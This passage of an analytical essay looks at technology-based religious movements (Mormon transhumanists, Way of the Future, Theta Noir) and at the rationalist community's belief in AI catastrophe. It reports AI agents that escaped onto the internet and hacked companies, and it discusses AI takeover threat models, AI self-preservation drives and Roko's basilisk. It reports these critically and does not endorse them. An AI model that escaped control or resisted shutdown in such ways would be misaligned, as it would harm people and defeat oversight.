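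Even so, the association describes itself as an advocacy network and "neither a religious organization nor affiliated with any religious organization", in a statement reproduced in LittleSis' *Mormon Transhumanist Association*. Members keep any church affiliation they already have.

*Brief History of the Mormon Transhumanist Association* (Cannon, 2017) dates the group's founding to March 3, 2006. By the end of 2010 it had 120 members, and in that year's survey, 77 percent belonged to the main Mormon church and 77 percent called themselves theists (Mormon Transhumanist Association, 2011). Cannon (2014) counted 413 members, after a year in which membership grew by 133 and only seven people left. The main church then had about 15 million members, so very few Mormons had joined. The low dropout rate is less impressive than it looks because membership requires little.

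The association's activities are modest but regular. RealClearReligion's *The Mormon Transhumanist Movement* (2016) describes an annual meeting in the public library in Provo, Utah, whose past speakers included the Mormon historian Richard Bushman and the anti-aging researcher Aubrey de Grey. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *MTA Year-End Report* (2025), the Utah chapter meets one Sunday evening a month, in Provo and on Zoom. The association's *New Frontiers* (2026) lists a conference called "Signs and Wonders" in April 2026 and a meetup on practicing atonement. Members also elect the association's directors, and Youngblood's *2025 Director Election Results* (2025) announced three new ones.

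The Mormon Transhumanist Association's finances are small, and its officers are unpaid. Its 2025 tax return, as given in Siviq's *Mormon Transhumanist Association*, shows revenue of $131,939, two-thirds of it from selling assets and only $32,069 from gifts. About 90 percent of its assets, or $277,553, were in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

### The New God Argument

Religious transhumanists' best-known piece of theology is the New God Argument, which Cannon and Joseph West first formulated in 2008. It is not meant to prove that God exists. Cannon (2026), in *New God Argument Version 4.0*, argues that anyone who trusts in humanity's superhuman potential should also trust in something that may qualify as God. "Superhuman" is a strong term here. Cannon (2010), in *Theological Implications of the New God Argument*, imagined descendants who differ from people as much as people differ from the species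 before them. The current version has five premises:

1. *Courage.* Human civilization probably will not die out before it becomes superhuman.
2. *Alignment.* Either humanity probably will die out first, or it probably will centralize power once it is superhuman, or superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than people are now.
3. *Decentralization.* A superhuman humanity probably will decentralize power.
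4. *Generalized simulation.* Either humanity probably will die out first, or it probably will not create many worlds that emulate its own evolutionary history, or a superhuman civilization probably created this world.
5. *Fecundity.* A superhuman humanity probably will create many such worlds.

Premises 1 and 3 rule out the first two options in premise 2, leaving compassion. Premises 1 and 5 rule out the first two options in premise 4, leaving creation. Cannon calls the combined result the God Conclusion: superhuman civilizations would probably be more compassionate than people are, and one of them probably created this world.

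If "probably" means "more likely than not", the reasoning is valid up to the last step. But two claims can each be probable even when it is improbable that both are true. If each is 60 percent likely and they are independent, the chance that both are true is 36 percent. If they are not independent, it could be as low as 20 percent. So someone could accept every premise and still think a compassionate creator is unlikely.

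Premise 4 adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. Suppose each original history leads to *N* emulated ones that look the same from inside. Emulations then make up *N*/(*N* + 1) of all these histories, or 99.9 percent if *N* is 1,000, so people who cannot tell which kind they live in should bet on an emulation. The argument assumes that a computer can produce conscious people and that people should reason as if they had been placed in one of these histories at random. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, but take them seriously.

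Premise 2 is the weakest. Cannon defends it by arguing that a superhuman civilization with decentralized power would depend on cooperation so extensive that it would be practically indistinguishable from compassion. But beings who can hurt one another may cooperate without extending that cooperation to beings who can't hurt anyone. Modern democracies spread power among their citizens but still raise billions of animals in factory farms, and the inhabitants of an emulated world would be in the animals' position. The premise also generalizes from how humanity will organize itself to superhuman civilizations in general, though the one that made this world might have a single ruler.

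An earlier version dealt with this problem more directly, holding that a civilization that creates worlds will treat their inhabitants at least as well as it thinks its own creator should treat it. Cannon lists nine earlier formulations of the compassion step and considers them weaker special cases of the current one. An academic analysis, *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, likewise finds that changes to the argument's structure have had little effect on its content. But the newest version leaves out the relationship a worshipper would care about most, the one between creator and created.

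The compassion and the creation are also in tension, because emulating human evolutionary history means repeating its famines, plagues and wars, which a more compassionate civilization has more reason to avoid. One reply from Mormon theology is that people learn to become like God through hardship. A believer can accept this, but the argument then relies on the theology it was supposed to support.

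Perhaps the deepest difficulty is that trust cannot affect whether someone created the world in the past. Cannon defends the courage premise partly on the practical grounds that people who trust that humanity will survive may help to make it true, but this is only a sensible attitude to the future. The argument therefore works best on transhumanists who actually forecast survival, dispersed power and many simulated worlds. They would find it hard to dismiss the idea of a creator as absurd, although this creator would be a civilization that had itself evolved. *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God* calls this idea of God "definitely non-standard". It is much closer to Joseph Smith's God than to the eternal creator of most Christian theology.

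### Smaller groups with shared members

Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 5* notes that Cannon also helped found the Christian Transhumanist Association, which brings a similar project to other Christians. ITPro's *Could you worship an AI god?* names Christopher Benek as the association's founding chair.

The Turing Church is mostly the work of one writer, Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist who once worked at the European Space Agency. Prisco hopes that future technology will deliver what the major religions promise, and set out this view in the 2018 book *Tales of the Turing Church*. When a critic called transhumanism a new religious movement, Prisco agreed in part but preferred the term "unreligion", for something with many of religion's benefits and none of its drawbacks. Readers of such a book count as an audience on Stark and Bainbridge's scale.

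The cryonics promoter William Faloon opened the Church of Perpetual Life in Hollywood, Florida, in 2013. It is closer to an ordinary church and encourages its members to expect radically longer lives. Some of its members also belong to the other groups. In a podcast episode in memory of the cryonics advocate Mike Perry, Lincoln Cannon recalls that Perry belonged to this church, Terasem, the Mormon and Christian associations and two immortality societies, so adding up the groups' memberships would count him several times.

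### Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski helped start Google's self-driving car program, now Waymo. In September 2015, according to state documents that Dezeen describes, he registered Way of the Future in California as a nonprofit religious corporation. Its purpose was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to improve society by worshipping it. Harris (2017), who interviewed Levandowski for *Wired*, found that the corporation's tax filings showed no activity, assets, income or expenses in 2015 or 2016.

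In February 2017 Waymo sued Uber, Levandowski's new employer, over trade secrets he had allegedly taken with him. In May Uber threatened to fire him if he did not cooperate with its investigation, and a day later he drew up the church's bylaws. Some people suspected a stunt because of the timing. He had registered the church two years earlier, so the lawsuit cannot have been his reason for doing that, but it may be why he revived the church. He told Harris that he had had more time for it since May.

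The bylaws made Levandowski "dean" until he died or resigned, and nobody could remove him. He could also appoint three of the four members of an advisory council. Two of the four disowned the role when Harris contacted them. Lior Ron, who had co-founded a self-driving truck company with Levandowski, was surprised to find himself listed as chief financial officer. A college friend had thought the "robot church" was a nerdy joke or a marketing ploy, let Levandowski use his name, and heard no more about it.

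Levandowski told Harris that "what is going to be created will effectively be a god," since people would have no other word for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. He expected it to take charge of the planet, and thought that trying to restrain it would fail and make it less friendly. He saw worship as a way to influence it. He asked whether people would rather be its pets or its livestock, and hoped it would look after them as its beloved elders and know who had helped it to power.

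A being can be both brilliant and cruel, so great intelligence is not an obvious reason to worship it. Levandowski's practical case for worship also works only if the machine rewards loyalty. A benevolent machine would treat people well even if they hadn't worshipped it, and worship would make no difference to an indifferent one. Levandowski gave no reason to expect that engineers would build a machine that rewards loyalty.

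He planned to have a gospel called the Manual, a liturgy, and probably a place of worship, but none of them existed when Harris interviewed him. The 2017 budget included $32,500 for rent and utilities and $1,500 in expected income from membership fees. The filings listed only one address, his lawyer's office.

Way of the Future very probably never held a service in these years. The Independent reported that it never had a physical location and did not appear to hold regular meetings or rituals. Its bank balance is stronger evidence, since a TechCrunch report reproduced on Slashdot found $175,172 in the account both in 2017 and when the church closed. If the church had used that account to collect fees, rent a hall or pay for a workshop, the balance would have changed.

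Levandowski began closing the church in June 2020, and it dissolved at the end of that year. It gave all its money to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organization. By then he had pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and received an 18-month prison sentence, which he never served because President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. He told reporters that he still believed AI would transform the world.

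In November 2023, Levandowski announced that the church was back. He told Bloomberg that "a couple thousand people" had come together in it, according to Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI*, but nobody else has confirmed that number. A year later, Valentino (2024) searched for these members in *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*. Apart from legal filings and press articles, the only trace online was a Reddit group with 342 members, including Valentino. The group posted a weekly prayer, one of which was AI-generated text about an intelligence longing to transcend itself. Valentino could not establish whether Levandowski was connected to the group. Its moderator and Levandowski's press team both declined interviews, and Levandowski had stopped mentioning the church in public. There is still no public evidence of a building, a service or a finished Manual.

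### Theta Noir

Theta Noir reverses this pattern in that it has plenty of ritual but does not claim to be a church. A group of artists started it in 2020 to make an album, then added symbols, poetry, movements and live rituals addressed to MENA, an imagined superintelligence that will end inequality. In 2023 they turned the story into an interactive game with encrypted messages for players to solve. On their website, they describe it all as "a performance art project" that creates "speculative counter-myths" about AI.

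The anthropologist Beth Singler nevertheless classifies Theta Noir as a new religious movement, and Mercer and Trothen include it among their examples. Both descriptions could be right, because people can perform a ritual as art and still come away with a shared sense of something sacred, which would count as religion under a functional definition. But classifying the group this way requires evidence about the participants. If they treat MENA as a character in a game, even a solemn one, Theta Noir is closer to immersive theater than to the Unification Church.

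### Why the coverage outran the congregation

Way of the Future could attract press coverage without a congregation. Solon (2017), in the *Guardian*, and the design magazine Dezeen both drew on state filings that *Wired* had uncovered. The word "Godhead" in an official form was newsworthy in itself, and Levandowski was already famous as the man at the center of a lawsuit between two of the best-known technology companies.

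The church was also useful as a symbol of Silicon Valley. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) suggested that the church might be "an early indicator" of how AI could change people's view of the world. An essay from the University of Chicago Divinity School presented Levandowski as one of thousands of AI specialists with grandiose visions. A monthly meeting of Mormons in Provo draws more people than the church did, but it is less useful as a symbol of Silicon Valley.

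The story stayed in circulation because other publications repeated it. Less than three weeks after Levandowski gave his figure of a couple thousand people, *On/File* (2023), in the religious trends newsletter Religion Watch, repeated it as "reported". In July 2026, *Anden i maskinen* (2026), an article in the Swedish magazine Fokus, still presented Way of the Future as a movement that worships AI, alongside Theta Noir and the more recent Church of Molt.

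Levandowski may not have minded. He told Harris that the idea had to spread before the technology did, and that he wanted people to talk openly about an AI god without finding it silly or frightening. The publicity served that aim even if nobody joined.

### Why some groups lasted

| Group | Self-description | Shared practice | Older tradition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terasem (2002) | A "transreligion" with secular nonprofits | Mindfiles, workshops | None | Foundation active, with $4.9 million in 2024 |
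| Mormon Transhumanist Association (2006) | Advocacy network | Monthly meetings, annual conference | Mormonism | Active in 2026 |
| Way of the Future (2015) | Church | None confirmed | None | Dissolved in 2020; relaunch announced in 2023 |
| Theta Noir (2020) | Performance art | Live rituals | None | Website online in 2026 |

A group's legal form explains very little about how long it lasts. Way of the Future had a state registration, a tax exemption and detailed bylaws, but it dissolved after five years. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, which denies being a religious organization, is now twenty years old.

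Ritual seems a more promising explanation for survival, because the surviving groups all give people something to do, but it can't be the whole explanation, since regular activity is partly what it means for a group to survive. The Mormon association's meetings also consist largely of talks, so they resemble a lecture series more than a liturgy. They do provide company, though. In most studies of conversion, people join through friendships with members, which a church that never meets can't offer.

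The Mormon Transhumanist Association has probably survived mainly because it draws on an inherited tradition. Its members mostly arrive with a shared scripture, a habit of meeting on Sundays and a belief that people can become gods. In his later work on why new religions succeed, Stark also put continuity with a familiar faith first among the conditions. In the association's *Brief Remarks from Several MTA Officers*, West describes how the association made his religion a resource instead of a source of conflict. Two other speakers, Dallin Bradford and Spencer Cannon, grew up with its ideas as second-generation members. The association has also outlasted its first president's term, whereas Way of the Future depended entirely on Levandowski.

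Terasem is the main counterexample, since it is older than the Mormon association and has wealthy founders rather than an established faith behind it. Wealth alone does not explain its survival, because Levandowski was also rich, and his church held $175,172, more than all the gifts the Mormon association received from 2021 to 2025. The Rothblatts also hired staff and stayed involved for two decades, though it is not yet known whether Terasem can outlive them. With so few groups to compare, any explanation is tentative, but the surviving groups seem to have had either a steady supply of members from an existing tradition or founders who kept giving money and attention.

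## The rationalist community and belief in AI catastrophe

Many members of the rationalist community expect superintelligence to kill everyone unless people learn to control it or agree not to build it, whereas Terasem and the Mormon transhumanists expect technology to save people. The community has no creed, clergy or membership list, but it has had far more influence than any of the technological churches. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays brought the community together, at first wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible.

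### Yudkowsky's change of view

In *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a mailing list message, the 17-year-old Yudkowsky announced two web pages "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth". In one, he proposed an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) sets out a schedule for building a "seed AI", which would start out less intelligent than a person but be able to redesign itself. Yudkowsky wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity and wanted AI to arrive first. He hoped for rich believers in Silicon Valley and "no interference from politicians", and he was prepared to move the project to Australia or China if American law got in the way.

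At first Yudkowsky assumed that a superintelligence would be good. He had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, so he expected a greater intelligence to have better ethics. By the time of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he was treating benevolence as something engineers would have to design, though partly as a precaution. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky and Ruby) gives 2003 as the year when he finally abandoned his original assumption.

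Yudkowsky broke with his earlier thinking while plotting a science fiction story about a physical effect that forces certain outcomes to happen. As he recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he noticed that this effect, natural selection and human intelligence all narrow the range of possible futures. He called anything that does this an optimization process. An AI of this kind takes in information, predicts where each available action would lead, and picks the action whose outcome its utility function ranks highest. With a different utility function, the same AI would steer toward a different future just as skillfully, and nothing in it checks whether the function is a good one. Looking back at a system he had designed in 1997, he concluded that it would have pointlessly wiped out humanity by turning everything within reach into generic tools, such as "computers without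 programs to run".

Yudkowsky helped start the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a seed AI, but the institute later gave its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). Now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it wants governments to intervene. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, 2025) argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that superintelligent AI will very probably pursue goals, that these will very probably be the wrong ones, and that building it would therefore be lethal. It also argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent this. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the same case in their bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,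 published in September 2025.

Much of the 1999 outlook survived the change. It still holds that one technology will decide everything, that time is short, and that a few people who understand the problem must act before everyone else catches up. AI has taken over the role nanotechnology used to play. But Yudkowsky gave up the belief he had planned his life around, explained why, and wrote that he had been stupid. Transhumanists say this willingness to revise separates a forecast from a revelation.

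### Texts, houses and a winter ritual

The community's main texts are the Sequences, essays on reasoning that Yudkowsky wrote mostly between 2006 and 2009. He also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction in which Harry investigates magic scientifically. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan (2025) finds an implicit promise in the Sequences that readers can learn an art of thinking better and thereby join a small elite that shapes humanity's future. Brennan, who is a rationalist, adds that newcomers instead find ordinary people whose mental techniques can be learned from an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook.

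Some of those newcomers moved in together. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, aimed to recruit talented young people. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed. He told Brennan that he used to get himself out of bed by thinking that "the lightcone" depended on his learning to program. (The lightcone is rationalist jargon for the entire future of the observable universe.) He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities, which Brennan describes as a common path. The community also has a conference center, Lighthaven, and the Center for Applied Rationality runs workshops on reasoning.

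The rationalist community's best-known ritual is the Secular Solstice, which one of its members, Raymond Arnold, first held in New York in 2011. The blogger Ian Duncan describes the December 2025 celebration in Berkeley in an essay translated by the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026). Nearly 500 people came to a concert hall, more than the Mormon Transhumanist Association's entire membership in 2014. A band and a 28-voice choir performed a program that moved from the distant human past to an uncertain future, while the chandeliers went out one by one. Many in the audience worked for organizations trying to build AI or restrain it.

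LessWrong's own surveys in the 2010s each drew roughly 1,000 to 3,000 replies. Most respondents were atheists, and the Harry Potter story was one of the most common ways they had found the site. Because respondents were volunteers from a single website, the surveys describe committed readers but don't show how many people shared their views.

Effective altruism is another route. The two movements share many members, and some effective altruists pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, a practice comparable to tithing. Recruitment can be ordinary. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived club at the University of Pennsylvania, where students ate cheap pizza and talked about their careers while the club's president struggled with his slides.

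### The charge that belief in AI risk is a religion

Critics often make this charge by applying religious labels. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) has chapters called "The prophet", "The gospel according to Harry Potter" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". John Horgan, introducing the Scientific American interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, compared Yudkowsky's beliefs to a geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead. A host of the podcast Clearer Thinking estimated that people associate five to ten traits with cults, including unusual beliefs and a charismatic leader, and start to call a group cultish when it has three or four of them. Many political movements and start-ups would also meet that threshold.

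A better case starts from Durkheim's idea of a moral community. Rationalists share a story about humanity's destiny, a body of texts, a yearly ritual and a duty that can determine a person's career, home and friends. Émile Torres, who co-wrote the TESCREAL argument, says in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that even the most extreme pessimists hope a safe superintelligence will eventually bring immortality and settlement of the stars. Many members do have this hope, though Torres overstates how uniform the community is. The hope supplies the new world that Geraci requires of a true apocalypse, so "quasi-religious" fairly describes the most committed part of the community.

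Members have four main replies, and they bear more on whether the belief is reasonable than on whether the community resembles a religion.

The first is that their arguments are public, but so is the New God Argument. The rationalists are helped more by the fact that events can count for or against some of their premises. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) points to AI agents that escaped from OpenAI onto the internet in 2026 and hacked other companies. Those incidents support the claim that AI systems can pursue goals their makers did not intend, but they fall far short of showing that such systems could kill everyone. *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) accepts that superintelligence is possible but disputes the last step, from superintelligence to extinction. It argues that extinction scenarios treat the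 world like a chessboard, on which the smarter player always wins, and ignore how long it takes to move material around the globe or prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing.

Members also express their predictions as probabilities, whereas a prophet would claim certainty. Pinker (2026), who is skeptical of AI extinction scenarios, reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. In a *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the title after adding "probably" before "dies". Numbers make disagreements clearer, but they can also make a hunch seem more precise than it is. Nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction of extinction, so people can check these forecasters only on nearer events,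 such as when AI will reach a given ability.

There is fairly good evidence that the community rewards dissent. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) urged LessWrong readers to reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 felt much like 2025, and it received a score of 228. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argued against deferring to Yudkowsky, partly because some of his early forecasts had failed. *More Was Possible*, Collier's review in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to the community, called the 2025 book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing. MIRI answered "moral clarity" when Alexander asked why he should fund it, but he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that most people in AI safety, including himself, were uncertain and confused.

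Still, these critics mostly dispute the odds, the timing or the quality of an argument, and Valentine explicitly did not challenge the focus on doom for the time being. Disagreement with outsiders can be less friendly. Alexander (2026) called Pinker's writing on AI dishonorable in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California forbids duels.

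The last reply is that many scientists outside the community share the worry. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom Bensinger and colleagues call the three most cited living AI scientists, all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio had spent decades researching neural networks at universities, so a shared subculture poorly explains their views. But surveys show that AI researchers as a whole are much more divided.

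### What AI experts believe

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale.

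Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Agreeing that researchers should be concerned is therefore very different from agreeing with Yudkowsky. Field also cites a larger survey of several thousand AI researchers, in which about 40 percent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent.

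Field found that answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could switch off any that misbehaved. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. The groups differed most on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, where safety researchers averaged 1.57 out of 5, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57.

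The skeptics were also less familiar with the safety literature. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

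That conclusion goes beyond the data. Familiarity with the term had a correlation of only 0.23 with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. The cause may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field's experiment counts against the conclusion too. Respondents read one of four short passages, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one ordinary news story. None of the passages clearly changed their minds, although a short passage is a weak substitute for reading a literature.

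The sample has other problems. Nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not take part, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to answer. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program that funded the survey. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered these questions. The 42 percent who said that AGI was too far away to worry about also answered before the rapid advances of 2026.

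### A small probability of a vast loss

Effective altruists often compare options by expected value, which means multiplying the size of each possible result by its probability. Suppose a donor has $100 million and malaria bed nets save one life for every $5,000, so spending the money on nets would save 20,000 people. The donor could instead fund AI safety research that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million.

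If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the research saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and the nets are the better choice. But if humanity's survival would allow 10 trillion more people to live, and enabling a future life counts as much as saving a present one, the research is worth about 10 million lives, 500 times as many as the nets. It would still be the better choice if it lowered the risk by only three in a billion, an effect far too small to measure.

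Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The donor's calculation has the same weakness, because a large enough prize can make almost any story worth acting on. Yudkowsky himself named this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to harm an astronomical number of people. But the donor's prize is finite, so evidence can lower the probability far enough to change the decision.

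The comparison with Pascal's wager fits belief in the danger itself less well. At Alexander's lower figure of one in five, the expected loss is 1.6 billion people who are already alive, which is serious even without counting future generations. People who reject his figure need an argument about AI, because a flaw in Pascal's wager would not show that the figure is wrong. The small probability in the comparison is usually the chance that one donation or career will prevent a catastrophe, which can be tiny even when the danger is large.

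Pascal's critics also asked which god to bet on, since another god might punish the bet. Donors face a similar question because work meant to reduce the risk could increase it. Transformer's *Book Review*, for example, argues that Yudkowsky's warnings about AI's power were intoxicating as well as alarming. If the research in the example had a 50.1 percent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49.9 percent chance of raising it by as much, its expected benefit would fall from 10 million lives to 20,000, the same number as the nets would save. Few people can estimate the effects of their work that precisely.

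### Roko's basilisk

The community's most notorious idea is a thought experiment that a LessWrong user called Roko posted in July 2010, a year earlier than Epstein dates it. It relies on four premises:

1. People will one day build a superintelligence that aims to do as much good as possible. Because it could have helped people sooner, it would prefer to have existed earlier.
2. It could reconstruct people from the past so exactly that torturing the copy would amount to torturing the original.
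3. People alive now can foresee that it might punish anyone who knew about it and did not help to build it, and this fear could make them help.
4. The threat works only if the machine would really carry it out, so it will, even though by then it can no longer change the past.

The fourth premise draws on a decision theory that Yudkowsky developed, in which an agent should follow whatever policy would have served it best given that others can predict what it will do. People reason similarly when they keep a promise after receiving the benefit, since nobody would have trusted them otherwise.

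Most rationalists reject the argument, and it has several weak points. A machine gains nothing by threatening people who have firmly decided to ignore such threats, so it would have no reason to follow this policy. Nobody can predict the reasoning of an unbuilt superintelligence well enough to bargain with it, and a different machine might punish those who helped. The second premise also depends on Moravec's view that a person is a pattern a machine can copy.

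Yudkowsky banned discussion of the basilisk for about five years, and Epstein quotes him as saying that the idea had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". The ban made the idea look like forbidden knowledge and helped to spread it. Epstein calls the basilisk a larger and more influential belief community than Way of the Future, but he names no group that worships it or organizes around it, and being distressed by an argument doesn't make its readers a religious community.

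Beth Singler, the anthropologist who studied Theta Noir, reads the basilisk as implicit religion, meaning commitments that function religiously outside any recognized religion. The title of her paper asks whether the basilisk is Roko's or Pascal's, and she finds older religious ideas among people who reject religion. Her reading fits the story, which has an all-powerful judge, a hell and a duty to help bring about the judge's arrival. It better explains why people remember the story than what rationalists believe, since most rationalists heard the argument and rejected it.

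### How the belief became a field

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues (2024) asked how a small network came to shape what governments, journalists and companies think about AI. They call this network an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and methods for producing knowledge. They argue that community-building and research reinforce each other in all four areas they studied: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A typical recruit might join a student club, read the forums, choose a career because of them, and then work at an AI company while reading the community's papers at night.

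Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix that the team began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. His fund paid for some computer science professors to take time off from teaching, and they treated the money like any other grant and didn't ask what project it served. His exchange soon collapsed, but the community kept growing. Ahmed kept meeting people in effective altruism merchandise who said they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community, which recalls Lofland and Stark's finding that friendship often comes before belief. Her most serious complaint was that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention that a project was connected to effective altruism.

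Hiding a connection between two experts makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether they reached the same conclusion independently. According to Huxiu's summary, Duncan similarly complains that the people who evaluate AI companies and those they evaluate belong to one circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances. But forums, fellowships and prizes also connect people in many ordinary academic fields. Ahmed and colleagues show how the community spreads its ideas, but they don't establish whether those ideas are right.

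According to the page for the interview *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed goes further and argues that the community keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency. Jurkovic (2026) expresses that urgency in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, giving early 2028 as a rough median date for superintelligence and telling nontechnical members to drop projects that will not produce results within 6 to 12 months. Whether this urgency is self-reinforcing or a sensible response depends on the forecast. Jurkovic bases it on an outside evaluator's report about how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, so the urgency does not come only from other members.

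The field is also less separate from academia than it was. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own institutions, safety researchers escaped academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro examined 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that safety research grew from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking AI ethics. Peer reviewers now see far more of this work, though the category includes misuse and the study of how AI models work as well as extinction. The field has kept its own priorities as it has grown, since only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers.

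### Leverage Research and the high-control groups

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs that have formed within the rationalist community. Some did little harm, but others isolated or exploited their members, and one, the Zizians, has links to six violent deaths. Brennan spoke to ten people connected with such groups, some of them Brennan's friends or former partners, and to others who knew the community in its early years. This closeness gave Brennan unusual access but makes the account less independent.

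The organization Leverage Research tried to produce a complete theory of psychology. Its Connection Theory described how a person's goals and beliefs fit together, and researchers drew charts of their own minds to find and fix problems. They also practiced "belief reporting", in which a person firmly intends to tell the truth and then says what they "really" believe. Someone who was briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship.

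When the theory proved incomplete, Leverage's researchers turned to bodywork and began to suspect that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first metaphorically. Over time, many came to think the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. Deciding who would fetch the groceries could mean working around somebody's beliefs about demons. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought one another with occult rituals.

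People who had been there say no single leader was to blame. In the worst research groups, everyone was both a victim and a perpetrator. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour "debugging" session might lie awake with panic attacks from her own. The Ruffian, a newsletter, compares these sessions to Scientology. Leverage housed, fed and employed its researchers, who mostly dated one another. Its groups kept their work secret even from each other, so the healthier ones could not check the others. One group that helped start a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal because it had a goal beyond working on its members' own minds.

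Brennan draws the same contrast between Leverage and Benton House. Both recruited idealistic young people who thought the future depended on them, and Blume was as vulnerable as many who came to harm elsewhere. But at Benton House, people learned to drive, played games and found programming jobs. In the groups that went wrong, members spent up to ten hours at a time on their psychology and their conflicts with one another. A theory about a housemate's hidden motives can grow indefinitely because, unlike a program, it can't be tested by running it.

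The danger was increased by values that rationalists admire, such as taking ideas seriously, or acting on whatever a convincing argument implies, and being willing to break ordinary rules to reach a goal. If human extinction is at stake, almost any sacrifice can seem justified. Brent Dill, who led a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus, persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve great things once he stopped being depressed, and that looking after him was therefore the best use of their time. Distrust of experts can also make people more dependent on a leader. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in several of these groups, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

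This does not make Yudkowsky a cult leader. Brennan describes him as uninvolved in running the community, surrounded by people who disagree with him, and opposed to social isolation. His essays attracted some people who wanted an authority to remake them, and people other than Yudkowsky took on that role.

Brennan's most debatable claim is that beliefs were the main cause of the harm. Many academics who study abusive groups treat beliefs as secondary to isolation, exhaustion and manipulation, but most of Brennan's interviewees insisted this was wrong in their case. They may be right, since Leverage's theory directly prescribed the sessions that hurt people. But former members, like the converts McKinnon studied, explain their past in the language they learned from the group, and rationalists learn to explain behavior by ideas. Leverage also had the isolation, long hours and dependence that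 the academics would expect, so its history is consistent with both explanations.

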